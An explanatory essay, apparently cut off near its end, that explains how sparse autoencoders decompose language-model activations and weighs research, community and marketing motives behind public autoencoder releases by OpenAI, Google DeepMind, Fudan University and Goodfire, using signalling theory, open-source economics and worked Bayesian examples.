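# What public releases of sparse autoencoders show about the priorities of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Fudan University and Goodfire

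## Sparse autoencoders and the five releases

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can often name. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network's internal activity produces its outputs. Between June 2024 and December 2025, four institutions published trained sparse autoencoders: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Fudan University in Shanghai, and Goodfire, a start-up with an interpretability product called Ember.

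### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called activations. Later layers compute with these numbers, and the last layer produces a prediction of the next token. A neuron is, roughly, one position in such a list. Some neurons in a language model stand for one thing, but most respond to several unrelated things, so the easiest way to read a model, finding out what each neuron stands for, mostly fails. Researchers call these mixed neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text.

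The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features (properties of its input) than it has neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in tiny networks with two dimensions in which to store five features. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored only the two most important ones, each on its own axis. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Directions that are not perpendicular interfere, so activity in one feature looks like a little activity in its neighbours, but the network can tolerate this noise because rare features seldom occur together. Large models have far more room for superposition because the number of nearly perpendicular directions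 grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. However, Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. A more recent overview, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), adds that a model may keep dedicated neurons for its most important or frequent features and compress only the rest.

Bricken and colleagues tried to build models without superposition, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. Their explanation uses a model with a single neuron that either fires or doesn't, and four features that never occur together, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, three tokens are equally likely in the remaining three quarters of cases, and the average loss (the penalty for wrong predictions) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two features, two tokens are equally likely in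 every case, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two features. The remaining option is to take a trained model and separate its activity into features afterwards.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

The method relies on a model using only a few of its features at once. For example, according to the announcement of *Gemma Scope* (2024), the first Google DeepMind release, a model will draw on relativity when the question is about Einstein and on eggs when it writes about omelettes, but probably not on relativity for omelettes. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions, not specified in advance, and rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few of them.

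It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector $x$ of $n$ numbers and turns it into a much longer list $f(x)$ of $M$ numbers, nearly all of them zero. The decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that list. In the notation of the technical report by Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the two steps are

$$f(x) = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

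Training sets the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero and, in some versions, small positive ones too. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one learned direction. A direction together with its level of activity is a latent, and the number of latents, $M$, is the autoencoder's width. Many authors call latents "features", but Lieberum and colleagues use "feature" only for the concepts that the language model is hypothesized to contain, to distinguish them from what the autoencoder learned.

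Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S\left(f(x)\right)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is a penalty on the activity of the latents, weighted by $\lambda$. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used the sum of all the activity levels, called the L1 norm, as the penalty. Lieberum and colleagues penalised the number of active latents. The average of that number over many tokens is L0, and a lower L0 means a sparser description. The two autoencoders in Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* have L0 values of 121 for the 70B model and 91 for the 8B model.

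Suppose a toy model has only three neurons, and their activations for the token "Paris" are $x = (3, 4, 6)$. The autoencoder has five latents, and a researcher has been able to label two of them. All offsets are zero. The encoder here measures how far $x$ points along each latent's direction.

| Latent | Direction | Encoder's reading | Activity kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 4 | 0 |
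| 3, "France" | (0, 0, 1) | 6 | 6 |
| 4, "city" | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | −1.2 | 0 |

Six times the "France" direction plus five times the "city" direction gives $(0, 0, 6) + (3, 4, 0) = (3, 4, 6)$, the original vector. Latents 1, 2 and 3 could also rebuild it, with activities of 3, 4 and 6. The reconstruction error is zero both ways, so the better solution is the one with the lower penalty. That is the first, because it has two active latents with activities adding up to 11, while the second has three adding up to 13.

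The readings of 3 and 4 are interference, which $\sigma$ must remove. The three common variants of the autoencoder remove it in different ways.

- ReLU sets negative readings to zero and passes the rest. It clears the −1.2, but only the offsets can clear the 3 and the 4, and offsets that large would make latents 1 and 2 read too low on inputs where they do belong.
- TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adopted for OpenAI's work, keeps the K largest readings and zeroes the others, so K = 2 leaves the 6 and the 5 and the loss needs no penalty term.
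- JumpReLU zeroes every reading below a learned threshold, separate for each latent, and leaves the rest untouched. Thresholds of 4.5 would do here, and the number of active latents can vary from token to token.

Autoencoders never rebuild the vector exactly. When Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on activations rebuilt by an autoencoder with 16 million latents, GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. A wider autoencoder rebuilds the vector more accurately at the same L0, though some of the extra latents only split a broad concept into narrower ones.

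The latents also come without labels. To interpret one, a researcher collects passages in which it is active and looks for what they share. Google DeepMind published an example that was active on "hot" in "hot cakes" and on "socks" in "knock their socks off", so it seems to track idioms. Cunningham and colleagues automated this process. They prompted a language model to describe a latent from sample passages, then prompted it to predict the latent's activity in other passages from that description alone. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. The first five latents in one layer scored between −0.11 and 0.57. On average, latents scored higher than neurons, clearly in early layers but barely in the last one. A person can therefore often name what a latent represents, but not always.

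Once a latent has a label, a researcher can also increase its activation and see how the output changes. The picture at the top of Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) shows a chatbot that normally says it has no personal preferences but says it loves plundering when its "pirate" latents are turned up.

### Sites, suites and transcoders

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which carries information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part, which then processes each token separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. Each autoencoder reads activity at only one site in one layer. The site can be the attention output, the MLP output or the residual stream.

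This is enough to ask which concepts are present at some point in the model, but following how the model gets from one concept to another takes a suite, which is a set of autoencoders trained consistently at many sites. Researchers who trace computations also use a related tool, the transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds its own input, whereas a transcoder takes the input to a component, usually the MLP, and predicts the component's output, again through a few active latents. A transcoder can therefore replace the component, letting a researcher see which incoming concepts produced which outgoing ones. However, on the smallest model they studied, Lieberum and colleagues found that at the same L0, transcoders damaged the model's predictions more than autoencoders on the MLP output did.

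### Why outsiders want the trained weights

In principle, any group can train its own autoencoders from a paper that describes the method well, but training them is expensive. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a broad review of the field, pointed out that sparse autoencoders can be orders of magnitude larger than the model they are meant to explain. A suite costs even more because it needs a separate autoencoder for each combination of layer, site and width. For *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) at Fudan trained autoencoders of two widths at four positions in each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with about eight billion parameters. That made 256 separate networks for one fairly small model. Lieberum and colleagues said this cost had limited research outside industry. Shared weights spare other groups from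 repeating the training, and He and colleagues hoped they would give researchers a common language, because two laboratories that download the same suite can discuss the same latent.

Besides money, outside researchers need access to the model's activations. An autoencoder is useful only with the model whose activations it learned to reconstruct, or a close relative of that model. Lieberum and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on a base model worked almost as well on its chat version. If the model is closed, as GPT-4 is, outsiders cannot get its activations, so they cannot test, extend or correct the published findings. To continue the work, they need both the autoencoder's weights and an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download.

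### The releases and the question they raise

OpenAI's release came first. *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) reported results on GPT-4, but outsiders could download only the autoencoders for GPT-2 small, an open model from 2019. The later releases are all for newer open-weight models. Google DeepMind used Google's own Gemma family, and Fudan and Goodfire used Meta's Llama family. Google DeepMind appears twice in the table because it also released autoencoders for the next generation of Gemma. The letters B and M after a model's name stand for billions and millions of parameters.

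| Institution | Type | Date | Model studied | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI company | 6 June 2024 | GPT-2 small | Suite of autoencoders and code, with a viewer that also displays latents from GPT-4 |
| Google DeepMind | AI laboratory within Google | 31 July 2024 | Gemma 2 (2B and 9B, parts of 27B) | *Gemma Scope*: over 400 autoencoders, covering every layer of the two smaller models |
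| Fudan University | University, working with two Shanghai research institutes | 27 October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | *Llama Scope*: 256 autoencoders and transcoders across all layers |
| Goodfire | Start-up | 10 January 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | One autoencoder for each model, at a single layer |
| Google DeepMind | AI laboratory within Google | 19 December 2025 | Gemma 3 (all sizes, 270M to 27B) | *Gemma Scope 2*: autoencoders and transcoders on every layer |

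OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Fudan University and Goodfire all publicly released sparse autoencoders within nineteen months. They may have had different reasons, since OpenAI sells access to closed models, Google DeepMind is a laboratory inside an advertising and cloud business, Fudan is a university, and Goodfire is a start-up looking for customers.

The research reading is that an institution trained the autoencoders for its own investigations and published them much as scientists publish the data behind a paper. The community reading is that it released them for other people's work, and would have trained less, or nothing, if only its own staff were going to use them. The marketing reading is that it released them to win customers, investors, recruits or a good reputation.

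These readings can all be true of one release. A research team may train autoencoders because it needs them, its managers may approve publication because openness looks good, and a doctoral student elsewhere may use the weights for a thesis. Goodfire described its autoencoders as the models that power Ember, and said in the same post that it hoped releasing them would speed up interpretability research. Both statements can be sincere. The question for each institution is how much each purpose mattered.

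## How a release can show what an institution wanted

Outsiders cannot observe an institution's purposes, so they have to infer them from what it says and does. Its actions are better evidence than its announcements, because a company that wants customers can write that it hopes to support the research community as easily as a company that wants to help doctoral students. Actions are especially good evidence if the institution would probably have acted differently with another aim. Economists have studied this kind of inference since the 1970s, mostly in job applicants and software companies.

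### Costly signals

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who cannot tell how productive an applicant will be and sees only the applicant's attributes. He used "signals" for attributes an applicant can change, such as education, and "indices" for those an applicant cannot change, such as age. The employer can learn from a signal only if it is easier to acquire for people who have the quality the employer is looking for. If it is equally hard for everyone to acquire, everyone makes the same choice, and the employer learns nothing.

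In Spence's example, workers in Group I produce 1 and workers in Group II produce 2. An amount of education $y$ costs a member of Group I $y$ and a member of Group II only $y/2$. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least $y^*$ of education and 1 to everyone else. Members of Group I do better without education if $1 > 2 - y^*$, and members of Group II do better with it if $2 - y^*/2 > 1$. Both conditions hold when

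$$1 < y^* < 2$$

If $y^* = 1.5$, members of Group I would end up with 0.5 by studying and 1 by not studying, so they don't study. Members of Group II end up with 1.25 by studying, so they do. The employer can now tell the groups apart, even though studying made nobody more productive. If $y^* = 0.8$, Group I would also gain from studying (1.2 against 1), so everyone studies and the diploma no longer helps the employer tell them apart.

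A costly signal of an institution's aims takes less net sacrifice from an institution that has the aim than from one that only claims it, because the first also benefits from the work itself. Suppose two companies each spend a month writing tutorials for their autoencoders. The company that wants outsiders to use its autoencoders gets what it wanted from that month. The company that only wants to look helpful gets a little extra reputation, which it could have gained by writing a blog post.

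A signal is informative about a quality only if it is harder to send for those who lack that quality. Spence noted that a signal can be informative about one kind of ability and useless for another. A rich institution can afford a very large training run more easily than a poor one, so the run helps distinguish rich institutions from poor ones, but without other evidence it doesn't show whether an institution is helpful or self-interested. Spence also pointed out that people who send a signal need not think of themselves as signalling. A laboratory may choose a permissive licence without considering how outsiders will interpret it, and the choice can still be informative.

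Spence limited the model to people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling, which fits AI companies badly because they publish often. If a company promises to maintain a tool and then drops it, researchers will trust its next promise less. Even a plain statement of purpose therefore puts some of the company's reputation at risk, so it is at least weak evidence of what the company wants.

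### Why firms give knowledge away

The economics of open-source software can explain why a profit-seeking company would release something for free, without assuming generosity or trickery. Lerner and Tirole (2002), in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, argued that a company gains from releasing its code if the release raises profits on a complement (something people want more of when they have the free product) by more than the profit it gives up on the code. They compared this to giving away the razor to sell more blades. Hewlett-Packard, for example, released software that helped programmers adapt Linux to its hardware. This strategy is most attractive to a company that is too small to compete in the market for the released product, or is already losing there.

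Goodfire's free autoencoders may raise demand for Ember, and Google DeepMind's may draw researchers to Gemma. A release that works badly is unlikely to do either, so even a company with a purely commercial aim has good reason to release something that works well. The usefulness of a release is therefore weak evidence of whether the institution wanted to help the research community or market its products.

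Outsiders can learn more from what a company keeps back than from what it releases. In 1998 Netscape published part of the code of its web browser under the name Mozilla. According to Lerner and Tirole, observers doubted Netscape's commitment because it was unwilling to publish large amounts of the code. They also objected to the first licence, which would have let Netscape turn the open project's results back into a proprietary product. Outside developers made only about two dozen postings in the first year, though probably more because the code was tangled than because of the licence. Netscape later adopted terms that ruled out such relicensing.

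Researchers call publishing some things and protecting others "selective revealing". Alexy, George and Salter (2013), in *Cui Bono?*, defined it as a firm's voluntary, purposeful and irrevocable disclosure of selected resources, usually knowledge, that it could have kept to itself. They argued that the firm can gain even from people who take the knowledge and give nothing back, because those people adopt some of its language and methods, which makes their later work easier for the firm to use. The Fudan team's hope that shared autoencoders would give researchers a common language is therefore consistent with both service to others and self-interest.

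Alexy and colleagues also described firms that reveal a solution in order to create a market. The engineering consultancy Arup worked out how people could use lifts during a fire, though the established rules were against it. Arup shared much of this knowledge with competitors and regulators but held back enough to stay ahead technically, and it became the leading authority in the new field of fire engineering. There is hardly a market yet for interpretability tools, so a start-up that sells them could follow the same plan.

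Joachim Henkel's *Selective revealing in open innovation processes* (2006) studied companies that work on embedded Linux, the version of the operating system built into devices such as routers. In a sample of 268, firms voluntarily published about half of the code they had developed and protected the other half, for reasons that varied by type of firm. LinuxDevices' *Munich/MIT Survey* asked 176 respondents about developments that might be useful to others. On average they had revealed 62% of the code, but only 49% when universities and hobbyists were excluded. A company that withholds part of its work is therefore not unusual, and the type of institution, an index in Spence's terms, is a reason to expect more openness from a university before looking at any particular release.

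Firms can share their work for reasons other than goodwill. In a formal model by Henkel, competing firms each need the same two technologies but don't value them equally, and in some cases they reveal their work voluntarily.

Autoencoder releases also resemble scientific papers, which companies publish in large numbers. *Why do firms publish?* (Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 164 studies and identified five incentives as gaining access to outside knowledge and resources, attracting and keeping researchers, supporting an intellectual-property strategy, building a reputation, and supporting commercialisation. Access to outside knowledge belongs to the research reading. Recruitment, reputation and commercialisation all belong to the marketing reading, which is therefore broad enough to cover both a company that wants to hire researchers and one that wants to sell subscriptions,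 although the two would behave differently. Intellectual property fits none of the three readings, since a firm may publish a result simply so that a rival can't patent it.

The list doesn't include service to outsiders, but the review was about incentives for firms, so helping others would appear only where it benefited the firm. The absence is a reason for some doubt that any company's release was meant purely to help the community, but it doesn't rule that out.

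### What to expect under each reading

The table sets out the conduct one would expect if each reading described an institution's main purpose.

| Evidence | Research reading | Community reading | Marketing reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | With a paper that uses the autoencoders, or soon after it | When outsiders can use them, ideally while the underlying model is still current; no link to a product | Beside a product launch, a funding round or a hiring drive, or just after a rival's release |
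| Scale | The layers, sites and widths that the institution's own experiments needed | More than its own experiments needed, including small models that outsiders can afford to run | Whatever makes the best headline or demonstration, or the part that the product already uses |
| Access | Weights and code sufficient to check the paper; sparse documentation | Permissive licence, standard formats, tutorials and tools | Attractive demonstration; restrictions on commercial rivals; the parts that the product depends on withheld |
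| Later conduct | Staff keep using the autoencoders until their questions change, then leave them | Repairs, answers to users and new versions, even after the staff's own research has moved on | Support while it helps sales, hiring or publicity, and little afterwards |

Some of these expectations separate the readings much better than others. A huge suite fits the community reading, but it also fits the marketing reading because it makes a good headline. A neglected suite fits the research and marketing readings about equally well. Repairs that continue after a team has lost its own scientific interest are more useful evidence, because an institution with only a research aim would have no reason to make them, and one with only a marketing aim would have a reason only if they still brought in customers or attention. Withholding is informative when a company publishes everything except the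 part its customers pay for, because the marketing reading easily explains that gap, while a lack of staff time could leave a gap anywhere.

### Putting numbers on a clue

Bayes' rule shows how far one observation should move a judgement. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that exactly one reading describes the main purpose of a release, and that before looking at the evidence an observer gives each reading a probability of one third. The announcement then turns out to promote a paid product. The observer thinks that such an announcement has a probability of 0.1 under the research reading, 0.1 under the community reading and 0.7 under the marketing reading. With $M$ for the marketing reading and $A$ for the promotional announcement,

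$$P(M \mid A) = \frac{\tfrac13 \times 0.7}{\tfrac13 \times 0.1 + \tfrac13 \times 0.1 + \tfrac13 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.7}{0.9} \approx 0.78$$

The other two readings fall to about 0.11 each. How far the judgement moves depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is under one reading than under another. Here it is 0.7 to 0.1, or seven. An observation that is very probable under all three readings, such as a sentence about advancing science, has a ratio close to one and barely changes the judgement.

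An announcement without any promotion is evidence against the marketing reading, but it is weaker than the evidence that promotion provides for it. Such an announcement has a probability of 0.3 under the marketing reading and 0.9 under each of the other two, a ratio of only three, so the probability of the marketing reading falls from 0.33 to 0.14.

The conclusion also depends on the probabilities the observer starts with. For a university with nothing to sell, an observer might start with 0.1 for marketing and 0.45 for each of the other two purposes. The same promotional announcement would then raise the probability of marketing to 0.44, so the observer would still think the release probably had another main purpose.

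Now add a second clue: the release came out on the same day as the product. Suppose that this, taken alone, also has probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. Multiplying the two clues gives

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.7}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.49}{0.51} \approx 0.96$$

That would be correct if, under each reading, the two clues were independent. But they probably come from one decision. If the communications department chose a shared launch day, it would naturally mention the product in the text. The correct calculation asks how probable the second clue $B$ is once the first is known:

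$$P(A, B \mid R) = P(A \mid R) \times P(B \mid A, R)$$

where $R$ is any of the three readings. Suppose that, when an announcement promotes a product, a shared launch day has a probability of 0.6 under the research and community readings and 0.9 under marketing. The result is $0.63 / 0.75 = 0.84$. If every promotional announcement came out on a launch day, whatever the purpose, the second clue would add nothing, and the answer would remain 0.78.

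The timing and wording of a release usually have a common cause, as do its scale and the number of sites it covers, which both depend on the computing budget. What the institution does a year later is more independent evidence, because by then the publicity is over and managers have had to decide again whether to spend staff time on the autoencoders. It still isn't fully independent, since a company with money to train a large suite also has money to maintain it.

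### Teams, budgets and missing cases

The researchers who train autoencoders and the managers who approve their release may want different things. Lerner and Tirole found two personal motives in programmers who contribute to open projects: better career prospects and recognition from their peers. Both motives are stronger when employers and peers can easily see the work, as they can when weights are public and carry the researchers' names. The company may worry that competitors will hire its most visible staff, but the visibility may also help it recruit.

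Employees may therefore push for more openness than their employer would choose. *Firms as Incubators of Open-Source Software* presents a formal model in which programmers may put more or less work into open projects than is best for the firm, and the firm responds with employment rules and incentives. In practice the conflict may be mild. Henkel looked for it in *Champions of revealing* (2009), using interviews and a large survey. The developers were loyal to both their firm and the open-source community, but he found no sign that ideology led them to reveal things that harmed the firm commercially. He thought managers were sometimes too worried about openness.

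A release shows that somebody in the company wanted it and that nobody with the power to stop it objected strongly enough to block it. This is good evidence of what the team wanted, but only weak evidence of what the company wanted. The choice of experiments and the technical report also mostly reflect the team's aims. A company's aims are easier to see in decisions that need its managers, such as licence terms, links to products, and whether anyone still has paid time to work on the autoencoders a year later. In a small start-up the same few people may make all these decisions, so the distinction between team and company matters less there than at Google.

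What a cost can show also depends on the institution's size. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a suite costs $100,000 in computing. For a university group with $500,000 a year, that is a fifth of its budget, and the group must have wanted the suite badly. For a company with revenue of $300 billion, it is one three-millionth, too small a share to show that the company cared. The company's interpretability team, though, can spend only its allotment of chips and its researchers' time, which Spence counted as a cost alongside money. The team's own budget is the right comparison for its priorities, but outsiders rarely know what it is.

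Public releases can also mislead outsiders about an institution's priorities because they leave out unpublished work. Lerner and Tirole warned that their observations came from a small sample of successful projects. Spence noted that if some kinds of job applicant never apply, the employer gets no data about them, and a false belief about them can survive indefinitely. If laboratories trained 100 suites for their own research and published 20, and trained 20 for marketing and published them all, outsiders would see equal numbers of each, although the laboratories had trained five times as many for research. Outsiders could be right about the purpose of every published suite and still be wrong about where most of the laboratories' effort goes. They know of at least one unpublished case, OpenAI's autoencoders for GPT-4.

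### Whether the inference is worth making

A sceptic could accept everything up to this point and still conclude that inferring motives from releases isn't worth the effort. Spence's employer eventually learns how productive each worker is and corrects any mistaken beliefs. No outsider ever learns why a company released its autoencoders, so the guesses are never corrected, and the conclusion depends on them. If the 0.7 in the example were 0.3, and each 0.1 were 0.2, the marketing reading would reach only 0.43. Neither set of numbers is obviously unreasonable. The theory adds to the problem, because complements and selective revealing can explain almost any generous act as self-interest. Companies also know what openness looks like and can imitate it. And a researcher can use working weights just as well whatever the motive was.

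I find the last point the least convincing part of the sceptic's case.

 

A doctoral student who builds a three-year project on a suite of sparse autoencoders needs to know whether anyone will fix errors in it. A public funder needs to know whether companies will keep supplying such tools or whether universities should train their own. Both have to judge what the institution wants, whether or not they state probabilities. Stating them at least lets two people who disagree find out whether they differ over the starting probability, the strength of a piece of evidence, or whether it is independent of another piece.

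Outsiders also get some feedback, though less than Spence's employer does. If a launch suggests that an institution mainly wanted to serve other researchers, outsiders can expect it to answer users and fix faults later. If it does neither, the judgement was probably wrong, or the aim didn't last. Spence's reasoning also explains why imitation has limits. Copying the language of openness takes almost no effort, but maintaining a tool for years is expensive for a company that gets nothing it wants from doing so.

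The sceptic is right that five releases are far too few to test whether 0.7 was a better guess than 0.3, so a figure such as 0.78 can illustrate the reasoning but can't measure a company's motives. Ranking the readings is a more modest goal, and it is reasonable when the same reading ranks first for all the numbers a fair-minded critic might choose. If small changes in the numbers change the order, the evidence doesn't settle the question.

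## The purposes the institutions stated

All four institutions said they wanted to help other researchers, but they had different people in mind and offered different kinds of help.

| Announcement | Intended readers | Benefit named | Next step for the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2024 | The research community | Easier training of autoencoders at scale | Read the paper, use the code, browse latents from GPT-2 and GPT-4 |
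| Lieberum and colleagues, July 2024 | The AI safety community | More ambitious interpretability research | Try the demo, then apply existing techniques to a modern model |
| He and colleagues, October 2024 | Interpretability researchers | Less redundant training | Download the weights and the training code |
| Goodfire, January 2025 | Researchers, and anyone with AI models of their own | Faster progress in interpretability | Download the weights, get started through Ember, or get in touch |
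| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | The AI safety community | Better auditing of models and stronger safeguards | Download the tools, try the demo and the tutorial |

### The help on offer

OpenAI mainly offered researchers a method. It hoped its paper would make it easier for others to train large autoencoders, which mostly helps those who can afford to train them. It mentioned GPT-4 in the title of its post and the 16 million latents in the line beneath. In the opening paragraph it said it was sharing a paper, code and visualizations. It waited until the last sentence to announce the release of the autoencoders for GPT-2 small, the ones outsiders could download.

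Gao and colleagues gave the release a similar place in their paper. Their three numbered contributions are a training recipe, scaling laws (formulas for how the reconstruction error falls as an autoencoder grows) and new measures of quality. They mention the downloadable autoencoders after the list, in a sentence that begins "We also release". Most of their suggestions for future work were for improving their own autoencoders and measurements. The readme file for the code, OpenAI's *Sparse autoencoders* (2024), opens with a two-item list of contents, followed immediately by installation instructions.

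This wording is typical of people publishing finished research along with whatever they can share. OpenAI also planned to test whether the latents could help it monitor and steer its frontier models. All of this is consistent with reading the releases as research.

The post also gives some support to the marketing interpretation, because customers could learn from the headline that OpenAI was able to look inside the model they were paying for. But the rest of the post offered them little reassurance about GPT-4. OpenAI warned that many latents showed no clear pattern, that it had no good way to check its interpretations, and that fully mapping a frontier model might take billions or trillions of latents.

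Google DeepMind and Fudan wanted to save outsiders from having to train autoencoders at all. Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind complained that much of the earlier work on modern models covered a single layer, and that some of it, including OpenAI's, used proprietary models. They wrote that their main goal was to help the wider safety and interpretability communities. They also justified parts of their suite by describing what outsiders might want to study. For example, they trained one series of autoencoders, each twice as wide as the last, so that researchers could compare what wide and narrow ones learn from the same data.

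Their paper ends with 25 open problems for other people to work on, compiled by its co-author Neel Nanda. Some are narrow, such as finding the procedure Gemma 2 2B uses to add numbers. Others are very broad, such as explaining what happens when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Four are about practical tasks, including detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). For these, Nanda asks for comparisons with fair baselines, so that autoencoders don't seem better merely because nobody tried the alternatives properly. Five more, under the heading "Red-teaming SAEs", are about looking for faults in the method. The first is whether autoencoders find a model's true concepts at all.

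A team that wanted the autoencoders only for its own experiments would have had little reason to list 25 problems for others to work on. The list could also benefit Google DeepMind. If outsiders solve some of the problems, the company can use the answers, and the work will have been done on a Google model. Lieberum and colleagues were open about this in their post, where they hoped to make Gemma 2 "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research". That would help researchers who need a well-equipped model to study, and it would help Gemma compete with Llama.

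Zhengfu He and colleagues at Fudan stated the narrower aim of reducing redundant training and saving researchers time and effort. They listed the suite as their first contribution, ahead of their improvements to the TopK method, which is the reverse of OpenAI's order. They thought research on sparse autoencoders was still somewhat disconnected from industrial-scale language models, and that a complete suite for a widely used model would help close the gap. They credited Gemma Scope as the example for their list of research directions, but their list is much shorter and covers three broad areas, such as applying methods developed for neurons to latents. They also kept some tasks for themselves, including further training on longer texts.

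Fudan had no product to mention, but a university group can still care about its reputation. The Llama Scope paper includes a table that lists its suite beside the work on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemma 2, and marks the first two models as proprietary. The table helps readers choose a suite, but it also places the Fudan team alongside three of the best-known AI laboratories, as one of only two teams in the table that worked on open models.

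### Goodfire and Ember

Goodfire opened its post by recalling the announcement of Ember, then explained that the autoencoders power Ember's API and SDK. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's program send requests to a company's servers, and an SDK (software development kit) is code that makes this easier. Goodfire added that the autoencoders had been instrumental in letting users discover what a model had learned and control its behaviour. Ember does both, so the released weights were a working part of the product.

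Goodfire also directed readers to Ember. It put the weights on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can download models, but its documentation and example notebooks were meant to get researchers started "via the Ember API/SDK". In the model card, the description published with the 70B autoencoder's weights, Goodfire referred readers to the Ember SDK to find out what the latents stood for. The announcement ends by inviting anyone who wants to apply similar methods to their own AI models to get in touch. That invitation is of no use to a doctoral student studying Llama, but a company that doesn't understand its own model might accept it and become a client.

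Goodfire listed its other stated aim, faster research, as the intended use on the model card. It used the same sentence on the card for the smaller autoencoder, with the model's name changed, and so presented a model with eight billion parameters as an example of a "large-scale" one. The sentence looks like standard text reused without much thought, which is a small reason not to rely on its exact wording. The card for the 70B model also describes Goodfire as a public benefit corporation, a company with a declared public purpose besides profit. That status applies to everything Goodfire does, including selling Ember, so it can't show why the company made this particular release.

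Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, a post about the same model, is more direct. In it, Goodfire said that easily available interpretability tools for a powerful model would enable "both new research and new products". If we take that statement at face value, Goodfire saw the two goals as compatible. There is no obvious conflict between them, since a researcher who finds a good use for the latents also shows future customers what they could buy.

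The announcement's wording establishes a commercial link beyond reasonable doubt, but it is less certain that Goodfire released the weights because of that link. Goodfire had already trained the autoencoders for Ember, so publishing them was an inexpensive way to help researchers, and a start-up would naturally write its tutorials for the software it already had. I still think the announcement is clear evidence that the release was meant as marketing, because a company that mainly wanted to equip outsiders would have had less reason to start them on its own service.

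### Google's two announcements of Gemma Scope

On the day of the research team's post, Google also presented Gemma Scope to software developers. *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* (Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), published on Google's developer blog, announced three additions to the Gemma 2 family: a new small model called Gemma 2 2B, a set of classifiers called ShieldGemma that filter harmful content, and Gemma Scope. It covered Gemma Scope last, after the small model's place on a public leaderboard, its speed on NVIDIA chips and the ways to run it on Google's cloud services. Google promised that with all three additions, researchers and developers could "create safer customer experiences".

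The technical report and the developer blog described the same tool rather differently. In the report, Lieberum and colleagues called sparse autoencoders an immature technique and said researchers still had to validate it and learn how to measure its performance. On the blog, Nanda and colleagues offered "unprecedented transparency" into how Gemma 2 makes decisions. A developer who read only the blog could easily have thought the method already worked.

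Nanda and Tom Lieberum put their names to both texts, so the same people were willing to describe the work more boldly to developers than to other researchers. Their co-authors on the blog were another research engineer, Kathleen Kenealy, and a product manager, Ludovic Peran. The research team thanked both of them for their help with Gemma Scope, so the researchers and the product staff were evidently cooperating.

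The developer blog is good evidence that Google saw promotional value in Gemma Scope. A developer choosing between open models might trust Gemma more because such a tool exists, without ever opening an autoencoder. The blog is much weaker evidence that Google funded the suite for that reason. Once the autoencoders existed, adding a few paragraphs to a product announcement took almost no effort, and a company with a product to promote would probably have written them whatever the suite's original purpose. Even on the blog, Google said its aim was to help the research community, and it directed readers to a free demo on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents. The model card has no sales pitch, only links from Lieberum and colleagues to the weights, tutorials, demo and report.

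### Two accounts of Gemma Scope 2

In December 2025, a post on Google DeepMind's website contrasted with one on a forum where researchers discuss AI safety. On the website, the company said Gemma Scope 2 was, to its knowledge, the largest open-source release of interpretability tools by any AI laboratory. It gave the amount of data stored and the number of parameters trained, and wrote of tracing risks across the model's entire "brain".

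The most promotional passage uses cancer research to explain why tools for large models matter. Google DeepMind cited C2S Scale, a model with 27 billion parameters that had helped to discover a possible new pathway for cancer therapy. It conceded that it had not trained Gemma Scope 2 on that model, and said only that the tools might be able to explain behaviour of this kind. The example is better publicity for Google's models than for the autoencoders. But the same post lists research that the first suite had made possible on hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), secrets stored in a model and the training of safer models. One would expect the post to cite such work if the aim had been to equip researchers.

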